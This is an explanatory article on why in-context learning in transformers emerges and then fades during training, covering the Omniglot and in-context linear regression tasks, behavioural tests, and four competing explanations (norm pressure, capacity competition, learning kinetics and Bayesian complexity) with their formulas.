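# Experiments that test why neural network solutions appear during training and then fade

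## Solutions that appear and then fade, and how they are measured

A transient solution is a way of solving a training task that a neural network learns and later loses while its training loss keeps falling. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step changes the weights slightly, based on a batch of examples, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. In several small, well-controlled tasks, the network first solves the task one way and then, over many more steps, replaces that method with another. Someone who watched only the loss would not notice the change.

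Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and from an ability called in-context learning, which can emerge early in training and then disappear. Researchers have offered four explanations. Training may favour whichever solution needs smaller weights. The two solutions may compete for the same limited parts of the network. The order in which they appear may depend on how fast the network can learn each one. Or the network may behave like a Bayesian learner that keeps a simple solution until the data justify a complex one. Nearly all the experiments that test these explanations rely on two tasks and a few measurements.

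### Transformers and two kinds of learning

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, images or labels, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The vector's length, called the embedding dimension or width, limits how much information can be stored at each position in the sequence.

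Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight based on how well their contents match, then copies over a mixture of information in those proportions. MLP layers transform each position separately, and earlier research links them to storing facts. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last vector into a score for every possible output.

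In-context learning (ICL) means using examples in the input to solve a task without changing the weights. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the examples as temporary training data that change only the network's internal activations. A language model uses ICL when a person gives it three invented words with their meanings and then asks about one of them. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from information that training stored in the weights. For example, a model trained on text where "Paris" appears next to "capital of France" thousands of times needs no examples in the input to name the capital.

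The best-known mechanism for ICL is the induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses how induction heads form in two-layer transformers. A head in the first layer copies information about the previous token into each position. A head in the second layer uses that information to find where the current token occurred earlier, and copies whatever followed it. If the sequence contained "A B" and A appears again, the output is B. When A is a picture and B its label, this classifies the picture by example.

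### The Omniglot task

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that shows which kind of learning a network uses. They found that in-context learning (ICL) emerges when items arrive in clusters ("bursty" data) and when there are many rare classes. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, adopted the design and trained for a hundred times as long.

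The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. In the default setting, Singh and colleagues used 1,600 characters ("classes") and all 20 drawings ("exemplars") of each. A training sequence consists of eight image-label pairs followed by a ninth image, the query, whose label the network must output. Three of the pairs show the same character as the query. Another three show one other character, so that the network cannot succeed by repeating the most common label, and the remaining two fill the context. Each character keeps the same label throughout training.

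The query's character always appears in the context with its label, so a network can find the match and copy the label, which is ICL. It can also memorize all 1,600 labels, since they never change, and ignore the examples, which is IWL. Both methods give the right answer on every training sequence.

The network in the main experiment had 12 layers and a width of 64, and the runs lasted up to 5 × 10⁷ steps, with two random seeds for each setting. Accuracy rose to a peak and then declined on a test that only ICL can pass, while it rose slowly on a test of IWL. The training loss kept falling. The 2022 experiments had stopped at 5 × 10⁵ steps, before the peak, so ICL had looked permanent under these settings. In the 2023 runs, ICL faded even though it could solve every sequence. Chan and colleagues had seen ICL fade in some other runs, but the data there included sequences with no example of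 the query's character, which ICL cannot solve, so IWL was expected to rise.

Repetition of whole sequences cannot be the reason. Singh and colleagues estimate that the task allows about 1.9 × 10²⁷ different sequences, whereas 5 × 10⁷ training steps with 32 sequences each use only 1.6 × 10⁹. Individual drawings do repeat, about 450,000 times each on average in the longest runs, so the network has many chances to memorize labels.

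The 2023 paper concludes that training has an asymptotic preference for IWL, meaning that IWL has the advantage in the limit of very long training. But any real run is finite, and an experimenter sees which solution is ahead when the run stops. A later study by the same group gives some reason for caution, because in one setting small transformers with MLP layers lost ICL and then regained it.

### Four behavioural tests

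Both routes give the same output on training sequences, so those sequences can't show which route a network takes. The tests therefore use sequences that never occur in training and for which the routes give different outputs. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses four such tests. Its version of the Omniglot task has fewer image-label pairs in each sequence (two, plus a query) but more classes (12,800, made by rotating and flipping the characters). The network has two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers.

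Suppose that in training the character X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25.

The ICL test replaces the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence. For example, if the context is X–0, Y–1 and the query is X, the correct output is 0. The stored label for X does not help, so only a network that reads the pairing from the context can beat chance.

In the IWL test, the context contains nothing that helps answer the query. For example, the pairs might be V–7 and W–12, the query X, and the correct output 24. The network must produce 24 from its weights alone, and a random guess among all labels succeeds once in 12,800 attempts (once in 1,600 in the default 2023 task). A network may fail even if it has stored the link between X and 24, because the correct label was always in the context during training and the link may work only when 24 is present.

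The test for context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the hybrid strategy, puts the correct label in the context but pairs it with the wrong character. For example, the context contains V–24 and W–12, the query is X, and the correct output is 24. The context supplies the label, but the link between X and 24 has to come from the weights. A network that scores well on this test and at chance on the IWL test is using CIWL. The 2023 paper included a precursor of this test in an appendix, and accuracy on it began to rise earlier than on the IWL test.

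The flip test makes the two strategies give different answers by swapping the labels, so the context is X–25, Y–24 and the query is X. A network that uses the labels in the context outputs 25, which counts as correct. A network that relies on stored labels outputs 24. A score of 1 therefore means that ICL controls the output entirely, and 0 means that CIWL does.

A network with only one strategy should get the following scores. The 2025 experiments score the ICL, CIWL and flip tests over only the two labels present in the context, so guessing yields 0.5.

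| Test | ICL only | CIWL only | Pure IWL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IWL | chance | chance | 1 |
| CIWL | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in the row for the IWL test, so an experimenter needs that test to tell CIWL from pure memorization. Singh and colleagues found that CIWL replaced ICL in their network. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, accuracy on the IWL test reached only 0.08%, where chance is about 0.008%. In the 2023 task, the correct label was also always in the context, so some of what that paper calls IWL may well have been CIWL.

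The tests can also differ on when fading begins. In the 2025 run, ICL and CIWL were both present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences (roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000), and the flip score fell steadily over that period. So a network can still pass the ICL test when stored labels already determine most of its outputs on the flip test. In one of the 2023 appendix experiments, a short run with 12,800 classes, the flip test showed a clear decline while the ICL test showed no sign of fading.

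### In-context linear regression

The Omniglot tests show which of two strategies is winning, but nobody can write down exactly what either strategy should output for every possible input. This can be done for a second task, linear regression, which Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to perform from examples in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each regression task is a vector w of eight numbers that links an input vector x to a target y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. Before training, the experimenters draw K such vectors from a normal distribution and keep them fixed. K, the number of distinct tasks, is called the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one of the K tasks with fresh inputs and noise, and contains up to 16 pairs of x and y. At every x, the network has to predict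 y from the pairs that came before.

Two predictors matter, and both have exact formulas. The generalizing predictor is the best possible one for tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution, including tasks the network has never met. It is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls its estimate towards zero when examples are few:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X is the table of inputs seen so far, y is the list of their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x. The formula does not include the K training tasks.

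The memorizing predictor is the best possible one for the K training tasks. Its technical name is dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error, and it estimates the task as a weighted average of the K stored vectors:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_K w_K, with p_k proportional to exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − w_k·xᵢ)² / 2σ² )

The weights p add up to 1, and p_k is large when task k fits the examples in the context well.

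Ridge regression and the memorizing predictor can give very different estimates. In a toy case, each task is a single number w, the training set contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and the context holds one example, x = 1 and y = 0.4. Ridge regression estimates w as 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32. The memorizing predictor puts a weight of about 0.96 on w = 1 and 0.04 on w = −1, so its estimate is 0.92. If more examples follow from a new task with w = 0.4, the ridge estimate settles at 0.4 and the memorizing estimate moves to 1, the nearest training task.

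For any finite K, the memorizing predictor has the lowest achievable training loss. When K was below a certain threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw the network's outputs approach ridge regression early in training and later move towards the memorizing predictor. The early approach is surprising because ridge regression has a higher training loss. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, call this effect "transient ridge" and reproduce it in a two-layer transformer, where the loss on new tasks falls and then rises again.

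The terms used for the two tasks do not match exactly. Both regression predictors use the context, so both count as ICL under the frozen-weights definition. The memorizing predictor uses the context to select something stored in the weights, so it is closer to CIWL than to pure IWL. For regression, the terms "generalizing" and "memorizing" are safer.

To place a network between the two predictors, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a relative-distance score. Write h for the network, G for the generalizing predictor, M for the memorizing predictor and dist for a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ (Euclidean distance, for instance). Then

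score = ½ × ( 1 + [dist(h, G) − dist(h, M)] / dist(G, M) )

The score is 0 if the network matches G exactly, because the fraction is then −1, and 1 if it matches M. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the same construction to two other tasks, estimating the mix of balls in an urn and a simplified version of item-label classification. In all three tasks, a network's behaviour falls mostly into two phases, one near G and one near M.

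The score equals 0.5 whenever the network is equally far from both predictors, even if it resembles neither, so an untrained network could score 0.5. The absolute distances therefore have to be checked too, and Wurgaft and colleagues report them. They also found that other candidate predictors, such as one that always outputs the average, stop describing the network very early in training. Another difficulty is that G and M give almost the same answers when K is very large or when the context is long and comes from one of the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues note that the two differ most when the context holds no more examples than the task has dimensions.

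Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, gave the same regression task to kernel machines, which are much simpler learners that fit data using a fixed set of features and have no attention heads or circuits. As the number of training samples n grew, the error on training tasks fell steadily, while the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. This task can therefore produce a version of transience without attention heads, whatever causes transience in transformers.

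### Peak, decay slope and crossover time

Singh and colleagues describe an ICL curve by its peak height (the best accuracy reached), peak onset (roughly when accuracy reaches that peak) and decay slope (how steeply accuracy then falls). These can change separately. For example, adding classes raised the peak and made the decay gentler, while adding variety to the drawings in each class at first raised the peak and made the decay steeper.

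The crossover time is the training step at which the later solution overtakes the earlier one in the network's behaviour. On the Omniglot task, this is the step where the flip score falls below 0.5 after its peak. In regression, it is the step where the relative-distance score rises above 0.5, which Wurgaft and colleagues define as the "time of transience". The later solution begins to form well before this point, as the long overlap between ICL and CIWL shows.

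Some papers measure when the transient solution peaks. The peak comes before the crossover, so the two times are not directly comparable. Raventós and colleagues record the step at which the network comes closest to ridge regression, and Carroll and colleagues record the step at which the loss on new tasks is lowest. The transient solution can also peak without a crossover. In the 2023 appendix, networks trained on 1,600 classes never scored above 0.5 on the flip test, though their ability to override stored labels rose and then shrank.

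### Grokking, the mirror case

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples first and generalizes much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small, artificially generated datasets such as modular arithmetic tables. They found that accuracy on unseen examples could jump from chance to perfect long after a network had fitted the training set, and that networks needed more training to generalize from smaller datasets. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, so it is not limited to one kind of data. They also removed it from the arithmetic tasks. Singh and colleagues call the loss of ICL, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because when ICL is lost, a more general solution gives way to a less general one. If an explanation of transience relies on a general tendency of training,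 such as a tendency toward small weights or simple solutions, it also has to explain why the general solution lasts in grokking.

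## Four explanations and the quantity each holds responsible

An explanation of transience has to account for both why the network learns the transient solution first and why it later loses it. Explaining one can make the other harder to explain. The memorizing predictor's lower loss could explain why it eventually replaces ridge regression, but then it's unclear why the network didn't learn it at the start. If the network starts with ridge regression because it is simple, the later switch is unclear. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem about earlier explanations, which tended to account for only the first appearance or the later loss.

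Each of the four accounts has a formula in which one quantity causes the switch between solutions. For norm pressure, it is the penalty for keeping the transient solution's weights large. For capacity competition, it is how strongly the two solutions exclude each other inside the network. For the kinetic account, it is how fast the network learns each solution, and for the Bayesian account, it is the difference in their complexity, weighed against the difference in their loss.

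### Norm pressure

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) gives the clearest formula for norm pressure. Nguyen and Reddy trained a one-layer transformer on a task like Omniglot, but with random vectors as the items and two labels, +1 and −1. Each sequence holds C item-label pairs (100 in most runs) drawn from a fixed set of K pairs, followed by a query that repeats one of the items in the context. They then simplified the network to a "minimal model" in which two separate parts contribute to the answer.

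The first part of the model is an attention head reduced to two numbers. One, β, sets how sharply the head focuses on the context item that matches the query. The other, w, sets how strongly the head pushes the answer towards that item's label. ICL requires both to be large. The second part is an MLP that receives only the query, so it can only memorize. The model adds the two parts' scores for the label.

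Let φ be the MLP's score in favour of the correct label. Once β is large, the head adds w to this score, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−φ − w)). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, or about exp(−φ − w) when the total score is large. Averaged over the items, the loss is about c·exp(−w), where c is the average of exp(−φ). The factor c is the loss that remains for ICL to remove after memorization. It is about 1 at the start of training and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes.

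Nguyen and Reddy then add weight decay on w alone:

loss = c·exp(−w) + λw²/2

A larger w reduces the first term and increases the second. The best value of w is where the slope is zero, which means c·exp(−w) = λw, or w·exp(w) = c/λ. Mathematicians write the solution with the Lambert function W, where W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential:

w = W(c/λ)

The table shows how the ICL circuit weakens while the MLP memorizes, for λ = 0.001. The last column gives the probability of the correct label if the model had only the ICL circuit.

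| Loss left by memorization, c | c/λ | Strength of ICL, w | Probability from ICL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.75 | 85.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 63.8% |

ICL fades because it has less and less loss left to remove, while the penalty for keeping w large stays the same. Nguyen and Reddy place the end of ICL at roughly the point where c has fallen to λ. The crossover on a flip test would come earlier, because that test compares φ directly with w, and the model gives the stored label as soon as φ is larger. If the MLP has memorized every item equally well, then φ = −log c, and for λ = 0.001, φ and w are equal at about 2.9, when c is still 0.054.

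With λ = 0, the slope with respect to w is always negative, so w keeps growing, though more and more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that this model needs some weight decay on the head, "however small", for ICL to fade. A smaller positive λ only delays the fading. For example, with λ = 10⁻⁶, w reaches 0.57 only when c has fallen to 10⁻⁶.

The formula penalizes the weights used for ICL but not those used by the MLP to memorize, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose weight decay also adds a penalty of ρλφ²/2 for the memorized score, where ρ is the strength of the penalty on memorization relative to that on ICL. The optimal mix then has w = ρφ, so ICL keeps control of the flip test permanently if ρ > 1 and loses it if ρ < 1. The norm-pressure account therefore requires the later solution to have the smaller weight penalty, which is far from obvious when memorization means storing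 thousands of labels and ICL needs only a single copying rule. In the one-layer transformer, Nguyen and Reddy reproduced fading only when they regularized the attention head more heavily than the MLP. They also warn that the effect of a single global λ on each subcircuit is hard to determine in larger networks.

Norm pressure also can't explain why ICL comes first. The formula for w applies only once ICL has formed. It gives the strength at which ICL would settle for a given c, but not how long ICL takes to form or how long c takes to fall.

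### Capacity competition

"Capacity" can mean total storage or the particular parts of the network that a solution needs. In the first sense, a network given too many pairs to memorize has to generalize instead. Nguyen and Reddy call this the naive hypothesis and set out to test it. It would explain why a large K favours ICL, but not why a network that can memorize everything begins with ICL and later drops it. In the second sense, two solutions need the same parts of the network, even if the network has enough weights overall. This competition could produce the switch that total storage doesn't explain, and Singh and colleagues turned it into a toy model in their 2025 paper.

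The toy model contains no transformer and no data. It consists of four lists of numbers that change by gradient descent, the same downhill procedure that trains a network. List a serves only ICL, list d serves only CIWL, and lists b₁ and b₂ serve both. Each list has a target, marked with a star. Each strategy has its own loss:

L_ICL = ‖a*⊗b₁*⊗b₂* − a⊗b₁⊗b₂‖²

L_CIWL = ‖d*⊗b₁*⊗b₂* − d⊗b₁⊗b₂‖²

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one list multiplies every entry of the others, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, which the simulations rescale by the number of entries. If any one of the three lists is zero, the whole product is zero, so a strategy works only when all its parts are in place. The full loss is

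L = (L_ICL + μ)·L_CIWL + α‖a⊗d‖²

Either strategy alone can solve the task, so Singh and colleagues multiply the two losses to make the first term small when either strategy is good. The offset μ makes ICL slightly worse than CIWL even when ICL is perfect. The last term, with strength α, penalizes having a and d at the same time. It represents the first layer of their two-layer transformer, where they found that the heads behave differently under ICL and CIWL. The shared lists represent the second layer, which both strategies use.

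In the main simulation, μ and α are both 0.1. Lists a, b₁ and b₂ have 20 entries each, and d has 160. Longer lists take longer to learn, so the setup makes CIWL slow to learn. ICL's loss dropped first, then rose again as d slowly formed and a returned to zero. Singh and colleagues ran 12 random seeds, and most followed this pattern, though in some the lists never left the flat region where they started.

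Evaluating the toy loss at its corners shows where the process ends. This assumes that the shared lists have reached their targets and that a completely missing strategy has a loss of 1.

| What has formed | Loss with μ = 0.1 | Loss with μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1.1 | 1 |
| ICL only | 0.1 | 0 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the offset in place, a network that has only ICL cannot get its loss below 0.1, and CIWL would remove that loss. There is also a downhill path from ICL to CIWL. Suppose ICL is complete and d has grown to a fraction v of its target. The loss is then μ(1 − v)² + αv². Its slope at v = 0 is −2μ, so the first small step towards CIWL always lowers the loss. As d grows, the competition term reduces a. A smaller a makes L_ICL larger, which increases the gain from completing CIWL. This continues until a reaches zero.

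If μ = 0, the same expression becomes αv². The loss is already at its minimum of zero and any growth in d raises it, so gradient descent stays there and whichever strategy forms first is permanent. The simulations with μ = 0 matched this. ICL formed first because its list is shorter, it stayed, and the competition term drove d to zero.

Competition alone doesn't determine which strategy remains, because the term α‖a⊗d‖² treats a and d identically. The lengths of the lists determine which strategy forms first, and the offset determines which one remains at the end. The competition term removes the other strategy. With α = 0 and μ = 0.1, CIWL would still form, but the loss would then be zero whatever the value of a, so ICL would remain too. A complete switch in this model therefore requires a difference in speed, an asymptotic preference and competition, and only competition is part of the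 capacity-competition account itself.

The shared lists help explain why ICL appears at all. Progress on b₁ and b₂ helps both strategies, so a network learning CIWL also learns most of what ICL needs. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In their view, ICL emerges because it lowers the loss, lies close to the path towards CIWL, and forms before CIWL is complete.

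Singh and colleagues chose the toy model's offset and list lengths to produce behaviour they had already seen, so reproducing that behaviour is limited evidence for the model. But the model also unexpectedly showed a brief rise in CIWL's loss just as ICL was nearly complete, and they then found a similar rise in the transformer's loss curves. They say they don't fully understand it. This match gives the model some credibility, but it would be much stronger evidence if other models of transience had been checked for the same rise and lacked it.

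### Kinetics

Nguyen and Reddy built their minimal model mainly to explain which solution a network acquires, and their answer is a race. Early in training, the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the C items in the context, so the matching item receives only about 1/C of it. For this stage they derive two growth equations:

dw/dt = (r/C)·(e^β − s·w)

dβ/dt = (r/C)·w·e^β

Here r is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes. The number s also depends on the MLP, lies between 0 and 1, and has little effect at first.

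β and w each speed up the other's growth, which produces a long flat stretch and then a sudden jump in ICL. Both growth rates are also proportional to r, so memorization slows ICL by removing the errors that ICL would learn from, even though the two parts of the model share no weights. Nguyen and Reddy regard this as the real source of competition.

ICL needs an initial push. The equations include one because e^β is 1 when β is 0, so w grows from the start. Nguyen and Reddy trace the push to chance imbalances among the labels. If a context contains more +1 labels than −1 labels, the query's label is slightly more likely to be +1, so a head that only averages the labels helps a little. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context equal numbers of both labels, the push disappeared and many more runs failed to acquire ICL.

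The time it takes to acquire ICL follows from the two equations. Near the start s·w is small enough to ignore. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives dw/dβ = 1/w. If w starts at 0 and β starts at β₀, this means that w² = 2(β − β₀). Substituting this into the second equation and integrating until β becomes very large gives

C·√(2π)·exp(−β₀) ≈ I_K(t), where I_K(t) = 2∫r dt

The quantity I_K(t) adds up the error that the MLP has left over the course of training. If the MLP can't memorize at all, for example because every batch contains new items, r stays at 1/2 and I_K(t) is simply t. The acquisition time is then

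t_ICL ≈ C·√(2π)·exp(−β₀)

For C = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is about 251 in the model's own time units, which are proportional to training steps. A slightly worse start (β₀ = −0.5) gives 413 and a slightly better one (β₀ = 0.5) gives 152, so small differences between random seeds lead to large differences in timing.

When K is finite, the MLP does memorize, r shrinks and ICL may never get enough error to learn from. Write I_K(∞) for the total over unlimited training, which Nguyen and Reddy interpret as the time the MLP needs to memorize K pairs. The network acquires ICL if

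t_ICL < I_K(∞)

Suppose I_K(∞) is 300. A network that starts at β₀ = 0 acquires ICL, because 251 is less than 300, and one that starts at β₀ = −0.5 never does. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with K close to the threshold. As they expected, most acquired ICL either early or not at all.

This condition also separates the kinetic account from the storage version of the capacity account. If the network can never memorize all the pairs, I_K(∞) is infinite and ICL always arrives eventually. If I_K(∞) is finite, the network can memorize all the pairs and the outcome depends on speed. Nguyen and Reddy measured I_K(∞) by training MLPs separately on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. It grew with K but was finite across that range, so the outcome in their network depended on speed. They don't rule out that storage limits matter elsewhere.

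The kinetic answer to the first question is that, with enough pairs, the network learns ICL before it memorizes them. One copying rule works for every pair, so the time to learn it doesn't depend on K, while memorization takes longer the more pairs there are.

ICL can last a long time because the loss left for the MLP to learn from shrinks by a factor of exp(−w) once ICL has formed. At w = 5.25, that loss is about 190 times smaller, so memorization continues, but very slowly.

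But this doesn't make ICL fade, because w never falls in the model without weight decay. To explain the fading, Nguyen and Reddy use the norm-pressure formula, w = W(c/λ). They therefore use kinetics to explain the order and the long delay, and weight decay to explain the disappearance. A flip score could in principle cross 0.5 without weight decay if the memorized score φ overtook w while w was still growing, but Nguyen and Reddy don't work out such a case. An experiment that removes weight decay would test only their explanation of the fading. If ICL still faded, that explanation would be wrong, but the growth equations could still be right about the order.

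The model's most questionable assumption is that the two parts are independent, since Singh and colleagues found two strategies that use the same second-layer heads. Nguyen and Reddy do have a test of it. After ICL has formed, the loss on ICL sequences should be about exp(−w). On IWL sequences the head copies the label of some unrelated item, which is wrong half the time and then costs about w, so the average loss there should be about w/2. Together these give

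L_IWL ≈ −½·log(L_ICL)

For w = 5.25, for example, the ICL loss is about 0.005 and the IWL loss about 2.6. A mirror-image formula applies after ICL has faded. Nguyen and Reddy found that these curves closely matched those of one-layer transformers that had gained and lost ICL. This supports the independence assumption for this task and this architecture, where the head reads the context and the MLP can read the query directly. The assumption is much less plausible in a transformer without MLP layers, like that of Singh and colleagues, because attention heads have to implement nearly all of both strategies.

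### Bayesian complexity

A Bayesian learner starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis and updates it as data arrive. If it strongly favors simple hypotheses at the start, it will use a simple one first and switch to a complex one once the data outweigh that preference. A large part of this account's appeal is that the same process explains both why a solution appears and why it fades.

Wurgaft and colleagues apply this to the generalizing predictor G and the memorizing predictor M. They write the logarithm of the odds in favour of M as a contest between loss and complexity. After t training steps,

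η = γ·t^(1−p)·ΔL − Δκ

ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, so it is positive when M fits them better. Δκ is how much more complex M is than G. The learner favours G when η is negative and M when η is positive.

The first term would be t·ΔL for an ideal learner that fully used every sample. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks are less efficient, because training loss tends to fall with training time as A/t^p plus a constant. Summing the A/t^p term over t steps gives a total proportional to t^(1−p). They treat γ·t^(1−p) as the number of samples an ideal learner would need to learn as much.

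For the second term, they start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries out a predictor. This can't be computed exactly, so they use four standard compression programs to compress each predictor's code and any stored numbers it needs, and take the smallest result. Only the memorizing predictor has to store a table of all K tasks. They raise each size to a power q because a short program isn't always easy for a transformer to carry out. Δκ is the difference between the two raised sizes, multiplied by log 2.

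At small t the complexity term dominates and G is ahead. The loss term then grows until η = 0, which gives the crossover time

t* = [Δκ/(γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−p))

If p were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, so doubling the complexity gap or halving the loss gap would quadruple the crossover time. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap by lengthening the table, and narrows the loss gap by bringing the two predictors closer together.

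Wurgaft and colleagues also use η to predict the network's outputs as a weighted average of the two predictors, where M has weight 1/(1 + exp(−η)). The predicted outputs are half M and half G at η = 0, and 88% M at η = 2. They fitted γ, p and q to the outputs of trained transformers, using the same three values across 11 training runs. The fit was very good, but it doesn't show that a preference for short programs causes the switch, since anything else that delays memorization more at larger K could have a similar effect.

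The formula also makes G the dominant predictor at t = 0, when the transformer is untrained and can't do ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and apply the formula only after a minimum amount of training, when a mixture of G and M describes the network reasonably well. So their account explains why G outweighs M early on, given that the network has already learned something close to both or to a mixture of them, but not how the network gets to G.

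Carroll and colleagues use a different measure of complexity. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, where many different weight settings give the same outputs. For a solution with average loss L on n training samples, the theory gives a quantity called the free energy:

F = n·L + Λ·log n

A Bayesian learner puts most of its belief in the solution with the lowest free energy. Free energy includes the term Λ log n, where n is the number of training examples and Λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC behaves like an effective number of parameters, and researchers have to estimate it from a trained network. The logarithm arises because, as n grows, only weights ever closer to the solution still fit the data well, and the volume of such weights shrinks roughly as n^(−Λ). This volume shrinks more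 slowly for a simple solution, which has a small Λ.

Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and an LLC that is higher by 20. The two free energies are equal when

0.01·n = 20·log n

The fit and complexity terms are equal at n ≈ 19,800. At n = 1,000, the fit term favours memorization by 10 and the complexity term favours the simple solution by about 138, so the simple solution is strongly favoured overall. At n = 50,000, the two terms are 500 and 216, and memorization is strongly favoured. If the loss gap is only half as large, 0.005, the crossover moves to n ≈ 42,600. This is slightly more than double because log n also grows.

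Carroll and colleagues use this to predict three patterns for in-context regression. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, memorization is more accurate but more complex, so the network should pass through ridge regression first. With a very large number, memorization is only slightly more accurate but much more complex, so the network should not switch to it within any practical training run.

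Taken literally, the formula predicts a very sudden switch. In the first example, the learner's belief in memorization would rise from 5% to 95% within about 650 samples, or 3% of the crossover value. But in the 2025 Omniglot run, the flip score fell steadily while the number of training sequences grew almost sevenfold. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues get gradual transitions because evidence accumulates more slowly in their model, with exponents that they fit to the data.

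Both versions rest on the assumption that training imitates Bayesian updating. Wurgaft and colleagues treat this as a modelling choice and judge it by how well its predictions turn out. Carroll and colleagues point out that gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, but suggest that some "as-yet-unknown principle" makes training follow a similar trade-off. A Bayesian learner considers all possible weights at once and can move its belief to a distant solution as soon as the data favour it, whereas a network trained by gradient descent has one set of weights and has to reach that solution in small steps. The network can therefore get stuck, or take so long that the theoretical crossover is irrelevant.

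This might explain a result from Carroll and colleagues' experiments. For any finite K, the memorizing solution has lower loss than ridge regression, so the free-energy formula implies that it should always replace ridge regression eventually. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks moved to ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues list insufficient training, limited capacity, networks losing their ability to keep learning, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent as possible reasons, and they leave the question open.

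They also leave out smaller terms in the free energy, assuming that these cancel between the two solutions. One of these terms contains the prior, the learner's belief before it sees any data. This omission matters for comparing the accounts because weight decay has the same mathematical form as a prior that favours small weights. A Bayesian learner with such a prior would also be under a kind of norm pressure, so the two explanations would overlap.

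The smaller, omitted terms matter for grokking too. In grokking, the generalizing solution appears later, even though it is simpler and fits the training data equally well. The main terms of the formula can't produce that order, because they should favor a simpler, equally accurate solution from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues say the omitted terms could in principle explain the order, but they haven't worked this out.

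## Why an ordinary training run cannot tell the explanations apart

In an ordinary experiment, a researcher trains a network, tests it at intervals and plots the scores. The plot shows a simple solution first and a more complex one later, while the training loss keeps falling. With more tasks, the switch comes later. All four explanations are consistent with these results.

Each account explains the delay differently. In the kinetic account, more tasks take longer to memorize. The same delay applies under norm pressure, because ICL weakens only as memorization removes the loss. In the toy model of capacity competition, storing more labels would require a longer list d, which forms later. In the Bayesian account, the memorizing predictor needs a longer table and gains less from it.

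The falling loss doesn't separate the explanations either. Under norm pressure, the best strength w of the ICL circuit satisfies c·exp(−w) = λw. The left side is the training loss before the penalty, so that loss equals λw and falls in proportion to ICL strength. With λ = 0.001, ICL weakens from w = 5.25 to 0.57 while the loss drops from 0.0053 to 0.0006. In the capacity and kinetic models, gradient descent lowers the loss by construction. In the Bayesian explanation, let m be the memorizing predictor's share of the mixture. For squared error, the mixture's extra loss compared with pure memorization is (1 − m)² times its value at m = 0. At the crossover, where m = 0.5, three quarters of that extra loss has already gone, so the loss curve may look nearly flat by then.

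### Weight decay as a prior

Norm pressure and Bayesian complexity overlap most closely, because weight decay and a Gaussian prior give the same training objective. With weight decay, training minimizes

L(w) + λ‖w‖²/2

where L is the average loss per sample and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Now take a Bayesian learner whose prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The prior for all the weights together is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²). If L is the average negative log-probability of the data, the probability of n samples is exp(−n·L(w)). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

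posterior ∝ exp( −n·L(w) − ‖w‖²/2τ² )

The most probable weights are those that minimize n·L(w) + ‖w‖²/2τ². Dividing by n doesn't move the minimum, which gives

L(w) + (1/nτ²)·‖w‖²/2

This is the weight-decay objective with λ = 1/(nτ²). In ridge regression, for example, the σ²I term in the formula comes from a normal prior with variance 1, and the same formula gives the estimate that minimizes the squared error plus σ² times the estimate's squared size.

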